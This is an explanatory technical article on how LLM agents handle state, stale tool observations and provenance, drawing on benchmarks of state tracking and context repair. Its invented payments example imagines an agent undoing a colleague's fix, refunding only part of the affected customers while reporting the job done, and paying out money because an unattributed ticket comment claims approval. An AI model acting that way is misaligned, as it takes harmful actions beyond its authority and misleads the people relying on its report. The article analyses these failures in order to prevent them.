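# State, provenance and context in LLM agents: what is current, complete and trusted

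## What an LLM agent sees and what it does not

A large language model (LLM) takes text and produces a continuation of it. On its own it cannot open a file, query a database or issue a refund. An LLM agent is a model run in a loop in which it can request such actions through programs called tools and read what the tools return. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way, and so does the service Slack uses to investigate security alerts. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only the information in the model's input. That input is mostly text, and it often doesn't show whether a result is still current, whether it is complete, or who wrote it.

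A second program, which practitioners call the harness, runs the loop. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, writes that it builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, stores the conversation and decides what the model may do without a person's approval. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also chooses what the model sees and the form in which it receives tool results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness more ambitiously, as a context-management system that aims to give the model everything useful at every step and "nothing irrelevant or misleading". To do that, a harness would have to detect which of its stored results have become misleading, and most current harnesses do not. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, report that existing agent programs offer little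 support for alerting a model that a fact it read earlier has changed.

### Tokens, role tags and the context window

Before a model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer that identifies it in the model's vocabulary. The model outputs more integers, which software converts back into text. Chat models work the same way, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and a template joins the messages into one string, with control tokens marking the boundaries between them.

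The markers that separate messages differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers around each user message, whereas Zephyr-7B, trained from the same base model, has a marker naming the role before every message. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. For many models, the template also adds the marker that opens the assistant's message at the end. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

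These role tags are the only built-in sign of who is speaking. OpenAI documents one such format, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every message starts with a reserved token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by a header that names the role. A second reserved token separates the header from the content, and a third ends the message. There are five roles, listed here with the highest priority first: system, for general settings such as the current date; developer, for standing instructions and the list of tools; user; assistant, for the model's output; and tool, for tool results. The format uses this order to resolve conflicting instructions, but whether models follow it has to be tested.

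The header of a tool message holds the tool's name, the recipient, and a channel, which separates internal traffic from text meant for the user. The content is whatever string the tool returned. In OpenAI's example, a weather tool returns sunny and 20 degrees. The format has no field for when the reading was taken, how much of the data the tool returned, or who wrote a text that the tool fetched. A developer can make the tool include this information in its output, but it is then ordinary content like the rest of the string.

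All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens for a single request. The limit covers input, output and, as OpenAI notes in its guide to conversation state, the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls the window the model's "working memory", as distinct from its training data. Several of Anthropic's Claude models accept up to a million tokens, but agents still fill the window. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, a complex security investigation at the company can span hundreds of requests and generate megabytes of output. Accuracy and recall also degrade as the window fills. Many harnesses therefore replace older material with a summary, a step known as compaction, which loses detail.

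### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through what happens between a request and an answer in Codex:

1. The harness assembles the input. It contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message on file permissions and network access, any instructions from the user's configuration files, a message naming the working directory and the user's shell, and last the request itself.
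2. The provider's server arranges these parts into one prompt, converts it to tokens and runs the model.
3. The model produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. In Bolin's example the call asks the shell tool to print the file README.md, and it carries an identifier.
4. The harness runs the command and appends three items to the input: one for the model's reasoning, one for the call and one for the call's output. The call and its output carry the same identifier.
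5. The harness sends the lengthened input to the server, and the process resumes at step 2.

A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Between steps 3 and 4, the harness may also refuse the request or stop to ask a person, because the model's reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision". In Bolin's example, the output item returned in step 4 consists only of a type, the identifier and a string with the contents of the file.

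### Each call starts from nothing

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that the interface is stateless and that developers must always send the full conversational history. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". If the model reads a log at nine o'clock and the harness leaves that log out of a request at noon, the model cannot see it when responding to the noon request.

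Both companies offer features that hide this. With OpenAI's interface, a developer can pass the identifier of an earlier response and the server looks up the history. Anthropic has a beta feature in which the server keeps a conversation until five minutes after its last request. In both cases the provider stores the history, but the model itself is unchanged. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every request, because the model has to be given them again.

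According to the same Anthropic page, previous assistant messages need not come from Claude, since developers may write them. So even the record of what the model said and did earlier is text that some program supplied, and the model has no private memory to check it against.

Resending everything on each pass through the loop takes a lot of computation. Suppose each pass adds 1,000 tokens. After 200 passes the prompt is 200,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens in total, about 20 million. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the computation for that part, so the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the session rather than with its square. Because the match must be exact, an edit near the beginning forces the server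 to recompute everything after it. Bolin explains that Codex therefore avoids modifying old messages where it can. When the working directory changes mid-session, the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message unchanged.

The cheap way to keep an agent's history is to only append to it. An observation from early in the morning is then still there at noon, with the same wording, position and tag.

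### State, observation, working picture and provenance

Liu and colleagues built a small example in which an agent maintains a shop's code. The agent read a configuration file that set free shipping for orders of 100 or more. An edit that the agent did not see then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answered no.

That wrong answer involves four things that ordinary talk of what an agent "knows" does not distinguish. State is how the world is at a given moment. In this case, the file now contains 50. An observation is the text that a tool returned at one moment, kept in the context as a snapshot, which here still shows 100. The model's working picture is what it treats as true when it writes its answer, here that orders under 100 are charged for shipping. Provenance is the record of where an observation came from (which file, lines and version),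 when it was read, and what has been done to it since.

LLM agents are built so that the model receives a tool's output but not the tool's state. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines running a tool as a function that takes the tool's current state, the name of the call and its arguments, and returns an output string and a new state. It defines the model as a function from strings to strings, *L*: Σ⁺ → Σ⁺, where Σ⁺ is the set of all non-empty strings. Only the output string is added to the model's next input, so the state is never an argument of *L*.

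Liu and colleagues write the context before step *t* as

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the prompt, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that followed. If action *i* reads a resource *R*, then *oᵢ* is the content of *R* at step *i*. Nothing ties *oᵢ* to *R* from then on, and once a fresh read would return something else, the observation is stale.

A harness can store an observation, compare it with a later one and delete it. It cannot do this with the working picture, which the model forms anew on each call from the text it receives. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists a model's internal reasoning, along with physical state and human intent, among the things that are not themselves code and that a harness can represent only partly, if at all. Provenance is easy to store. For every observation, the system that Liu and colleagues propose records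 an identifier of the source, the version read and the range covered. For a file, the version is a hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, so any edit changes it. This record need not be part of the text the model receives.

### An invented example

The following case is made up, but each of its parts is commonplace.

At 09:00 a user asks an agent to look into complaints from customers whose cards were charged for orders that never went through. The agent reads the payment service's log, which shows errors. At 10:40 a colleague of the user deploys a fix, and the errors stop. During the morning the agent also queries the database for failed payments. There are 2,340, but the query tool returns only 100 rows and gives no total. The agent also opens the support ticket, where someone has commented that finance has approved all refunds. At 11:30 the user comes back and asks the agent to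 put things right.

The model chooses its next action after receiving the standing instructions, followed by the items below as one string. A short tool call from the assistant comes before each tool result.

| Role tag | Content |
|---|---|
| System | General settings, including today's date |
| Developer | Standing instructions and definitions of the tools |
| User | The request to look into the complaints |
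| Tool (log reader) | Lines from the payment service's log reporting errors, the last of them stamped 08:58 |
| Tool (payments query) | 100 rows, each with a payment number, a customer and an amount |
| Tool (ticket reader) | The text of the ticket and its comments, among them the sentence that finance has approved all refunds |
| User | The request to put things right |

The deployment at 10:40 has no row because no tool call involved it. The number 2,340 does not appear anywhere. The user's two requests are a few thousand tokens apart, and nothing between them shows that two and a half hours passed.

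The agent could easily make three mistakes. It may assume the log shows the service's current state and restart the service, or roll it back to an earlier version, undoing the colleague's fix. It may assume the 100 rows are all the failed payments, refund those and report the job finished, leaving 2,240 customers without refunds. And it may treat the comment as the finance department's approval and pay out money without knowing who wrote it. Each of these actions would look reasonable to a person who could see only the table.

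### Missing information and unused information

Whether all three can fairly be blamed on a lack of intelligence in the model depends on what the context contained. Information is missing when the context does not show a fact the model needs, and unused when the context shows the fact but the model fails to act on it.

Making a model more intelligent does not supply missing information, because a model is a function of its input. Suppose the colleague deployed the fix on one morning and nobody did on another. If the agent's tool calls returned the same text on both mornings, the model receives the same string and produces the same answer, or with random sampling the same spread of answers, even though the right repair differs. A better model is a different function, but its input is the same string, which doesn't show whether the fix was deployed. It can detect that information is missing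 and get it from outside, for instance by reading the log again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, ran an experiment that happens to separate the two cases. They wrote four example conversations by hand for each of 76 scenarios, had GPT-4o generate more on the same pattern, and kept 1,864 of these after filtering. In each, an agent had used a tool and the user then asked for something that depended on the earlier result. Each conversation came in three versions that differed only in how much time had passed before the last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which the judges were confident. They scored each model by averaging the rate at which it called the tool when people wanted it to and the rate at which it refrained when they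 did not, so guessing would score 50%.

Without timestamps, the models scored about as well as guessing, and could hardly have done much better, since the three versions of a conversation were then identical. Cheng and colleagues next added the clock time to the start of every message, which let the models see how much time had passed, but none reached 65%. The models had therefore lacked the information at first, but mostly failed to use it once they had it. The scores measure agreement with human preference, not whether the data had changed, and the models are from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher. Cheng and colleagues also considered further training on such conversations promising, as one would expect if the fault is in the model rather than its input.

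A harness can show a model facts it would otherwise not see. For example, some Claude models receive a line after each tool call stating how many tokens of the context window they have used and how many remain. Anthropic compares a model without this line to a contestant in "a cooking show without a clock". A model that receives the line may still not use it to plan its work.

The payments example contains some of each. The system message gives the date but not the time. If the last request included a clock time, the model could work out that the newest log line was more than two and a half hours old, and a model that ignored this would be leaving information unused. The deployment would still be missing from the context until the agent reread the log or the harness reported the change. The total of 2,340 is also missing, though a capable model might infer from the round 100 that the tool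 stopped at a limit. The role tag shows that the comment came through the ticket reader and not from the user. The context doesn't show whether the comment's author could speak for finance, and rereading the ticket would return the same sentence.

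## How well language models follow facts that change within a text

In the payments example, the agent never saw the fix that a colleague deployed at 10:40. If the context instead includes every change, in order and in plain words, the model has all the information it needs, and a wrong answer means it failed to use that information.

Computer scientists call this task state tracking. It begins with a starting state *s*₀ and a list of updates *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, each of which turns one state into another. The model has to give the state that results from all of them:

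*s*ₙ = *a*ₙ(… *a*₂(*a*₁(*s*₀)) …).

### A small example by hand

Three boxes hold a key, a coin and a ring. Someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then of boxes 2 and 3, then of boxes 1 and 2 again.

| Update | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | coin | ring |
| Swap 1 and 2 | coin | key | ring |
| Swap 2 and 3 | coin | ring | key |
| Swap 1 and 2 | ring | coin | key |

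The key ends up in box 3, but none of the three instructions mentions a key. Only the swap of boxes 2 and 3 involves box 3, and its effect depends on what the earlier swap put in box 2. The order of the instructions also matters, because the key would end up in box 1 if boxes 2 and 3 were swapped first.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts updates into four tiers, which it illustrates with variables in a program. A value may be set once and never changed (x = 4), overwritten (x = 4, and later x = 2), or computed from its current value (x = x + 3). In the fourth tier, two variables swap values.

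If updates overwrite a value, a reader needs only the last one, because setting x to 4 and then to 2 has the same effect as setting it to 2. If they add to a value, the reader needs all of them, but in any order. If they swap values between variables, the reader needs all of them in order.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most language models today are transformers, neural networks that pass all the input tokens through a stack of layers in parallel. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used this to derive a limit on what transformers can compute, by comparing them with circuits.

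A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a size at most polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can reproduce any transformer whose internal numbers have on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. A transformer of this kind that answers straight after reading can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

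Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, explain that any sequence of rearrangements of three objects reduces to two running counts: whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the number of rotations modulo 3. Threshold circuits can count, so they can track these rearrangements with constant depth.

With five objects, which have 120 possible orders, no such reduction is known. Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, in which a circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and the standard conjecture is that it is larger, though nobody has proved this. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can track five boxes correctly through texts of every length.

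Logarithmic depth would be enough because swaps can be combined in pairs. A first round of pairing turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, a second leaves 250, and ten rounds leave one. Li and colleagues found signs that trained models combine updates in a similar way. They trained small transformers, mostly with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 permutations. They then replaced some of a model's internal activations with activations from an altered input to see which ones affected the answer. Some models appeared to combine neighboring permutations layer by layer. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then combined permutations to determine which of the remaining orders was correct. They found no evidence that any model processed the updates one at a time. Accuracy was perfect up to about the length of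 the training sequences and fell steeply on longer ones.

The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs and requires exactly correct answers, so a given model may well solve short cases. Its condition on numerical precision matters less, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. The bound also applies to some of the best-known alternatives to the transformer. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, tested two of them, S4 and Mamba, on permutations of five objects, and like transformers they needed more layers for longer sequences. The most important condition in practice is that the model does not read its own output, so the theorem does not cover models that reason in writing.

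### Writing the steps down

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, and all its layers run again to produce the next token. In the box example, the model can write out the contents of the boxes after every swap, so it only has to apply one swap to the latest line at each step.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of intermediate steps it writes before answering. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any process with a finite number of states, including swaps among any fixed number of boxes. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The proofs use a slightly modified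 transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on permutations of five items, with and without visible reasoning. Without it, the model gave the right result for only 3 of 100 sequences of two permutations. It mostly repeated the latest permutation as the result. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. As Lee notes, the theorem can't explain the failures at length two because it applies only to long inputs. However, *Think Fast* (2026) reports that, on a different test, the best models can reliably follow data through five or six hops without written reasoning.

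Lee also gave ten models from 2026 a longer task. Each document assigned five people to rooms and then listed 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, one per line, and the model had to say where everyone ended up. There were five documents at each length. With reasoning turned on and no tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five 1,000-swap documents right. GPT-6.2 Sol and a Gemini 4 model got four, Grok 4.7 got one, and the other four models got none. With only five documents, a model that succeeds 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty tries.

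Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at every length, in line with the proportional growth in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. One of the models that failed, Nemotron-3-Ultra, used up its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every 1,000-swap document without reaching an answer.

Lee then asked the models only to list who had swapped with whom, 50 lines at a time, and used an ordinary program to combine the swaps. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document, including the four that had solved none of the longest ones by reasoning. So those four could read each update but had failed to combine them. However, the lines had a fixed format, so a simple text pattern could extract the swaps just as accurately in a fraction of a millisecond.

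### Old values and the latest one

Agents mostly need to know the latest value of something, such as the text of a file, the status of a ticket or the balance of an account. They seldom need to compose a thousand swaps. A tool that reads a file returns its whole current content, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from the edits. The new value overwrites the old one, and Petty and colleagues prove that a single layer of an idealized transformer can handle overwriting.

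Some of an agent's work requires composition. To predict a program's output without running it, a model has to follow variables that feed into one another. Petty and colleagues took Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The proportion of such steps was close to zero in many samples and close to 100% in many others. A coding agent can often run the program instead of predicting its output.

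Even overwriting can be hard for models when the old values remain in the text, as they do when the harness only appends to the history. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a method from the psychology of memory, where researchers have long known that earlier associations interfere with the recall of later ones. They gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the last value of each key. The main experiment used 46 keys, each with between 3 and 400 values, and mixed the updates for different keys together.

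Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. Mid-sized models started at 100% and, with one exception, were at 0% by 400 updates per key. The largest models still had relatively high accuracy at that point, so the decline toward zero that Wang and Sun describe across all models is a projection for the largest ones. With fewer updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back in the stream, and eventually models also gave values that had never appeared.

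Longer texts are harder for other reasons, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length constant. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Text length alone can't explain this drop, though the control is imperfect because a question about more keys also requires a longer answer.

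Across 30 open models, larger models tended to be better at resisting interference from old values, regardless of the length of their context window. Size and window length together explained only about a quarter of the variation, so other differences between models also mattered a lot.

Wang and Sun tried telling the models to disregard old values, for example by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, but accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 percentage points. Errors then clustered around values just before the instruction. A fake exchange in the middle of the stream helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up answers, and a new user message introduced the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Apparently the models responded more to a boundary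 between tasks than to a plain statement that the earlier text no longer applied.

Written reasoning helped little here, unlike with the swaps. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, and only one of the reasoning models did better. They could test the reasoning models only up to about 100 updates, because with more updates the models ran out of room for output.

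These experiments ended on May 5, 2025. The closest measurement of 2026 models is StateBench, a benchmark by Petty and colleagues that has a tier for overwriting. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all performed strongly on that tier. StateBench uses at most 16 variables rather than 46, so it is easier in that respect. An agent that rereads a configuration file ten times in a morning has a task closer to the easy end of both tests than to 400 updates of 46 keys.

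### What happens as the text grows

StateBench allows a cleaner comparison of lengths than most tests, because Petty and colleagues derive all four tiers from the same source sequences. The tiers have the same number of variables and the same update positions, and differ only in the kind of update. The sequences contain 8 to 64,000 assignments, in six formats including program code and spreadsheet cells.

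For smaller models, overwriting gets harder with length. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, learned it at those lengths. Some failed as soon as the sequences grew longer, while others, which encoded position differently, kept working up to roughly ten times the training length. Two general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters reached only about 90% on overwriting, even in their best format, and did worse on longer texts. The four frontier models had no such trouble with overwriting, but on self-referential updates and swaps, all four fell to the level of guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

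Part of this collapse may come from models reaching their output limit. Lee repeated part of the test on other items from the public data, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and recorded how often each model hit it. Lee also ran the GPT models with four times that limit and high reasoning effort. In another version, each model could write and run a program.

| Model, kind of update, input length | Correct of 30 | Hit the output limit | Correct with four times the limit and high effort | Correct with a code tool |
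|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-referential, 32k | 17 | 13 | – | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swaps, 32k | 4 | 24 | – | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-referential, 32k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32k | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-referential, 16k | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16k | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus was right on every self-referential update it finished, so its 13 failures on those updates came from hitting the limit, not from losing track of the state. It finished too few swap items to judge. The two GPT models finished nearly every item but got nearly all of them wrong, and giving them more space and effort barely changed that.

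GPT-6 Sol's failure on StateBench is surprising because the slightly newer GPT-6.1 Sol got through 1,000 room swaps. The texts differed as well as the model versions. StateBench mixes swaps with resets and carries out each swap through a temporary variable, while the room documents state each swap in one plain sentence. Petty and colleagues found that format alone can make a large difference, at least for smaller models.

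Composing updates gets harder as the sequence gets longer, because each update is another chance for error. If a model handles each update correctly with probability *p* and errors are independent, it gets *n* updates right with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.999, that is 90% for 100 updates and 37% for 1,000. A single error also persists, because every later swap acts on a wrong arrangement. In one of Lee's longest runs, a small model misread event 278 of a sequence, and the recorded state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. With overwriting, an error lasts only until the next write to the same variable.

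Qwen3.8-27B shows a similar decline even when it reasons in writing. In Lee's test, it got every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 permutations right. It got every intermediate state right in 6 of 8 sequences of 128 permutations, and in 1 of 4 sequences of 256. It never reached its output limit. The sample is small, but the results suggest that writing out the steps removes the theoretical barrier, while ordinary mistakes still accumulate.

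### Early guesses in a long conversation

In conversation, the model itself often supplied the value that needs replacing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user states a task bit by bit. They split existing test questions into pieces that together held the same information as the originals. One question concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long it takes him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the facts one message at a time. A model that answers after hearing about the 20 and the 60 will say three hours. When the user later mentions the melting, the right answer becomes five hours, but the model's earlier answer of three is still in the context.

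The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. The tested model could answer at any turn and often made several attempts, and the conversation ended in success as soon as one was right.

In tests by Laban and colleagues, models' average performance fell from 90% when the whole task came in one message to 65% when it came in pieces. These figures are from the paper's introduction, while its abstract gives an average drop of 39%. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task widened greatly. The researchers attribute this to models proposing full solutions too early, filling gaps with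 assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their earlier answers. To check that splitting the tasks had not garbled the questions, they also tested the models with all the pieces in a single message.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulated user is a weakness. They argue that it probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, since real users wander off the subject and do not always supply every fact in the end. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the simulator's errors worked against the tested model in less than 2% of them.

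The strongest models in that study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025. Work from 2026 suggests that training can recover much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold off answering while information was missing, and then to answer as they would have if given the whole task at once. On Laban and colleagues' split tasks, this raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7%. The researchers call the failure "largely closeable". However, they tested five models on a fairly small set of questions, and a gain on a weak 8-billion-parameter model doesn't show how much of the problem remains in the largest ones.

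*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, found that reasoning helps in conversation too, raising scores by 7.1 to 14.0 percentage points across five families of models. When the researchers removed the model's own earlier messages from the history and kept only the user's, the state drifted less in one type of dialogue, which fits Laban and colleagues' account of models that rely on their own guesses. In another type, the assistant's messages helped to preserve constraints that the user had mentioned only in passing, so a harness can't fix the problem just by deleting everything the model wrote.

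Confusing an old value with the current one is the failure that has declined most in larger and newer models, at least when there are few variables to follow. The best models can now compose changes over hundreds of steps when they have room to write out their work, but they still fail on longer or more awkward texts. In Lee's test, a code tool improved composition far more than extra reasoning did, and models with the tool got at least 24 of 30 correct in every row. Acting too early has been harder to reduce. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, reasoning helped least on the items where the correct action was to wait.

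## Observations that have gone out of date

Even a model that follows updates perfectly will miss one that never appears in its input, such as a colleague's edit to a file the agent has already read.

### What makes an observation stale

Liu and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *oᵢ* be an observation that came from reading a resource *R* at step *i*, let *C*ⱼ be the context at a later step *j*, and let readⱼ(*R*) be what the agent would get by reading *R* at step *j*. The observation is stale at step *j* if

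*oᵢ* ∈ *C*ⱼ and *oᵢ* ≠ readⱼ(*R*).

In the shop example, the context still holds a free-shipping threshold of 100, but a fresh read would return 50. If the harness had deleted the old reading, the agent would have had no threshold instead of an outdated one.

A stale observation doesn't always lead to a mistake. Liu and colleagues count a failure only when the agent treats the old reading as current and its output conflicts with a fresh read. The shop agent failed on an order of 60 but would have been right about an order of 120, which ships free under either threshold.

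The definition does not depend on age. An agent's copy of a file stays accurate for a week if nobody edits the file, but a share price can be out of date within a second. Some researchers use "stale" to mean old. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) calls an observation stale once it falls outside a window of recent turns, and replaces its content with a placeholder. The paper says that this is a working rule and does not measure whether the content still matters. A harness that follows the rule could remove an accurate copy of a file from an hour ago and keep an outdated one from two turns ago.

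In the payments example, reading the log again at 11:30 would return lines written after the 10:40 fix, which show no errors. The context still contains the lines from 09:00, so that observation is stale.

The observation would also be stale if nobody had deployed anything, because the log would by then contain newer errors. Whether it counts as stale depends on how *R* is defined. If *R* is "the latest lines of the log", the observation goes stale as soon as the service writes another line, but if *R* is "lines 1 to 400", it never does, because the service only adds lines at the end. Under either definition, the agent is wrong to believe after 10:40 that the service is broken. A useful staleness check therefore has to reread whatever the agent's next decision depends on, which here is the latest lines.

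### Forty questions about files that change

To measure how often agents rely on stale observations, Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and changed one or more sentences that the answer depended on, for example by changing a year. The agent could search the files, open them and submit an answer. As soon as an altered sentence entered the agent's context, the test program restored the original sentence in the file. The correct answer was the one the original sentence supported.

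All three models answered all 40 questions when nobody altered the files, so the questions themselves were not too hard. With the alterations, the researchers compared four ways of running the agent:

| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the history untouched | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Added an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
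| Required the agent to view the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Repaired the context (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

With the history untouched, the models answered about half the questions correctly. In the GLM 5.2 runs, which the researchers examined closely, many of the wrong answers repeated the altered number, year or name. Some of the correct answers may come partly from training, since HotpotQA dates from 2018.

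The alert was a line the harness added to the next tool output, naming the modified file. This gave the agent the information it had been missing, and it could have retrieved the current text with one more call. Still, 40 of the 120 runs ended in a wrong answer.

After the alert, GLM reopened a file in 18 of its 40 runs and got 17 of those right. It got only 6 of the other 22 right. GLM could use the current text once it had it, but often didn't reopen the file to get it. The agent chose whether to reread, so the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways, though the gap is very wide. In 14 of the 22 runs without a reread, the agent also had little chance to act on the alert, which arrived only around the time it tried to submit an answer. The alert didn't identify the changed sentence either.

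In the third row of the table, the agent had an extra tool that showed the old and new wording side by side, and the harness rejected any answer until the agent had called it. This setup raised the scores but used by far the most tokens. In 21 of its 40 tasks, GLM called the tool at least twice because another file had changed since the previous call.

### How Concord repairs the context

Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, doesn't rely on the model to react. It corrects the context before the next call, in three steps:

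1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, version and range, and its position in the conversation.
2. When a source changes, Concord looks up every observation that came from it, including those held by other agents, and checks whether the change overlaps with the part they read. An edit to line 300 of a file leaves a reading of lines 1 to 50 valid.
3. Concord then repairs each affected observation. Depending on its settings, it can replace the old text with a fresh reading, attach a warning, leave the text out of later requests, or make the agent read the source again before it continues.

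In the experiment, Concord chose between two of these repairs according to the size of the edit. It corrected the old observation in place if the old and new passages had the same number of tokens and differed in at most a fifth of them (or at most two tokens, for very short passages). It did the same if the passages scored at least 0.78 for similarity. For larger changes, it removed the old text and told the agent to reread the file.

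The perfect score shows that repair works once the harness detects a change, but it is little evidence of how often a harness would detect one. The prototype detects only writes that pass through one function, and the benchmark made all its changes that way, so Concord could not miss any. In ordinary use, changes made by a colleague's text editor or a deployment script would bypass that function. An operating system can report changes to local files, but for a remote service the harness has to check repeatedly, which can miss rapid changes, or rely on the service to send notifications. The 40 tasks also involved only local files and were short, averaging four to five steps under Concord.

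The overlap check misses new lines in a log because they are added at the end and don't overlap with the lines the agent read. A harness that applied the check to the 09:00 log would mark it as valid all day. Someone has to configure the harness to treat the latest lines as the relevant ones for this source.

Repairing an observation also doesn't correct the conclusions the model has already drawn from it. Suppose the agent reads the threshold of 100 and writes in its plan that orders under 100 pay for shipping. Concord can change the tool result to 50, but the plan will still say 100. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. It matters because models rely heavily on their own earlier statements, as the experiments on split-up tasks found. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during a task, reports the same problem in agents that had already received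 signs of the change. Failing models often kept to their earlier plan and repeated the same calls with similar arguments. One kept retrying a route after it had become blocked.

Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the arrangement that required agents to view the changes. The saving in computation may be smaller, because correcting an old tool result in place invalidates the prompt cache for everything after it, while adding an alert at the end does not.

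### Judging by the clock

Many sources offer no way to monitor changes. An agent that looked up hotel prices this morning can judge whether they are still current only from how much time has passed and how quickly hotel prices tend to change. Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc dataset to test this judgement. The highest score among the 18 models tested was just over 55% without timestamps and below 65% with them.

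The 76 scenarios cover sources that change at very different speeds. There are 29 slow ones, such as baggage rules and patent records, 25 of medium speed, such as hotel rooms and weather forecasts, and 22 fast ones, such as auction prices and train delays. The researchers scaled the waiting times to match:

| Speed of change | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 3 minutes | about 3 days | about 3 months |
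| Medium | about 3 minutes | about 3 hours | about 3 days |
| Fast | about 3 seconds | about 3 minutes | about 3 hours |

Three days is therefore a medium wait for a baggage rule and a long one for a hotel room. A model deciding whether to call the tool again has to combine the elapsed time with what it knows about the subject, so a fixed interval won't work well.

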